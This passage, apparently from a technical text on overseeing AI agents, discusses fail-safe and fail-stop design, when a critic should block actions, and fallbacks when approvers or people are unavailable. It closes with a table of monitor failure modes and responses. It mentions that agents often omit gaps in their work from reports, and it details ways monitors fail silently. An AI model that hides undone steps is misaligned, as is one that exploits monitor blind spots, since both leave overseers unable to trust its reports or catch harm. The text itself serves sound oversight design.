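A block is a sensible fallback only if stopping is safe. Massacci traces the idea that a refusal is "fail-safe" to the assumption that denied access is a safe state. That assumption was reasonable when a system's purpose was to use information, because a person who couldn't open a file did no damage with it. It is less reasonable for a system that controls a heater or an aircraft.

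The same assumption underlies the inaction baseline in many impact penalties, and it fails for a car on a motorway. Lindner and colleagues point out that comparing the car's behaviour with inaction from the start of the task doesn't help if the system took over from a human driver while the car was moving. Experts can sometimes write a safe policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Lindner and colleagues regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

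The blocking threshold shows how much this matters. Let C be the damage that stopping does whether or not the proposed action was harmful. Blocking is then worthwhile only when

p > (B + C) ÷ (B + H)

With B at 1, H at 200 and C at 0, the threshold is 0.5%. If C is 100, it rises to about 50%. If C is above 200, even an action that is certain to do harm is better than stopping, so making the critic stricter would make the system more dangerous.

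The remedy is a fallback with a smaller C, which often requires the system to act. A car might slow down, switch on its hazard lights and pull over where there is room. If the kitchen robot is frying onions when its critic goes offline, it should turn off the burner, put down the pan and call the owner. The designer has to approve these steps in advance, because the robot may need them when nobody is available to approve them.

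Software can have the same problem. If the critic blocks an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records, it can leave some records in the old database and some in the new one. A better design has the approver judge the whole operation before it begins, and gives the agent a tested way to finish or undo the operation.

### Fail-stop and fail-safe

Engineers call a component fail-stop if, when it fails, it halts before producing a wrong result and the rest of the system can detect the halt. They call a system fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a harmless state. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe makes the train brake. A system can have a fail-stop component without being fail-safe. An autopilot that switches itself off and sounds an alarm may be fail-stop, but the aircraft is safe only if a pilot can take over in time.

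A language-model critic that crashes can halt in a way the rest of the system detects (fail-stop), but one that misjudges an action gives no such signal, so a wrong approval does not trigger a fallback automatically.

Seeded tests can bring a critic somewhat closer to fail-stop behaviour. If the critic allows three seeded harmful actions in a row, the system could withdraw the critic's authority and require another approver until somebody has investigated. This would alert the overseer to breakdowns that would otherwise be silent, though only those that the seeded actions can reveal.

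### When the approver or the person is missing

When an approver gives no verdict, the system can either let the action through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Failing closed is the better default wherever stopping is safe, because an overseer is more likely to notice stalled work than missing checks.

Claude Code mostly fails closed. If the critic's answer is missing or unreadable, the action doesn't run. Anthropic says that Claude Code retries requests to the model up to ten times after temporary failures, waiting longer each time. If the company's servers return ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code can end the agent's turn. Actions that don't need the critic, such as reading a file, can still run when it is unavailable.

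The system fails open in one place, when one agent hands its finished work back to another. The critic normally reviews that work, but if the critic isn't available, the report still reaches the receiving agent, with a warning to verify it. This is less risky than running an unreviewed command, but the harm may already have happened, and the receiving agent may not check carefully.

A missing verdict should also look different from a denial. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that an action is unsafe. Without that distinction, the agent might abandon a good approach, and an overseer who counted denials might think the critic had become stricter. Claude Code shows the difference in the conversation. But when Claude Code can't read the critic's answer, it leaves the blocked action out of the list where users normally review denials.

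Sometimes the person is unavailable instead. If an agent in auto mode tries to delete something critical, such as the home folder, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and starts a two-minute countdown. If the user doesn't answer, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent carries on with other work. After three unanswered requests, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately, until the user sends a new message. Treating silence as "no" is sensible here, since the agent can usually wait to delete a folder.

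Anthropic has also changed what happens when an unattended run reaches the limit on denials. In March 2026, Anthropic said that the run would end because there was nobody to ask. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A few wrong blocks therefore no longer stop the rest of a night's work. But without the obvious signal of a run ending early, a run that skipped a blocked step can look complete.

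An overseer can keep the advantage of letting the agent continue if the system itself lists every step that was blocked and left undone in the final report. She shouldn't leave this to the agent, since agents often fail to mention gaps in their work. Anthropic provides a way to run a program whenever the critic denies an action, and that program could send her the details directly.

### Matching the response to the failure

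The table combines these choices with the signals discussed earlier. Where stopping is dangerous, "hold the action" means moving to a safe state the designer has prepared.

| Failure | Signal | Trigger | Fallback | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysis under an impact penalty | The task is undone | A missed deadline | A person does the task or lowers λ in small steps | The agent may start to cause side effects as soon as it becomes useful |
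| A single wrong block | A denial in the log | None needed | The agent tries a safer path | A poor substitute or a dropped step |
| Repeated wrong blocks | Several denials close together | Three in a row or 20 in a session | Ask a person, or leave the step undone and report it | Nobody reads the report |
| Wrong approval of a serious, foreseeable kind | The type of action | An "ask" or "deny" rule | Hold the action for a person, or refuse it | Actions that the rule doesn't recognise |
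| Wrong approval by an unsure critic | Low calibrated confidence | Confidence below the threshold | Ask a stronger model, then a person | Confident mistakes |
| Wrong approval by one of two monitors | The other monitor objects | Disagreement | Hold the action and ask a person | Mistakes that both monitors make |
| Wrong approval that no monitor questions | None until somebody looks or the harm surfaces | Random selection or an outside report | Undo what is still reversible and search for similar cases | Rare harms and long delays |
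| A broken critic that still gives verdicts | Missed seeded tests | Three misses in a row | Withdraw its authority and use another approver | Faults that the tests can't reveal |
| No verdict | A timeout or an unreadable answer | The first missing verdict | Retry, then hold the action | The overseer may mistake an outage for strictness |
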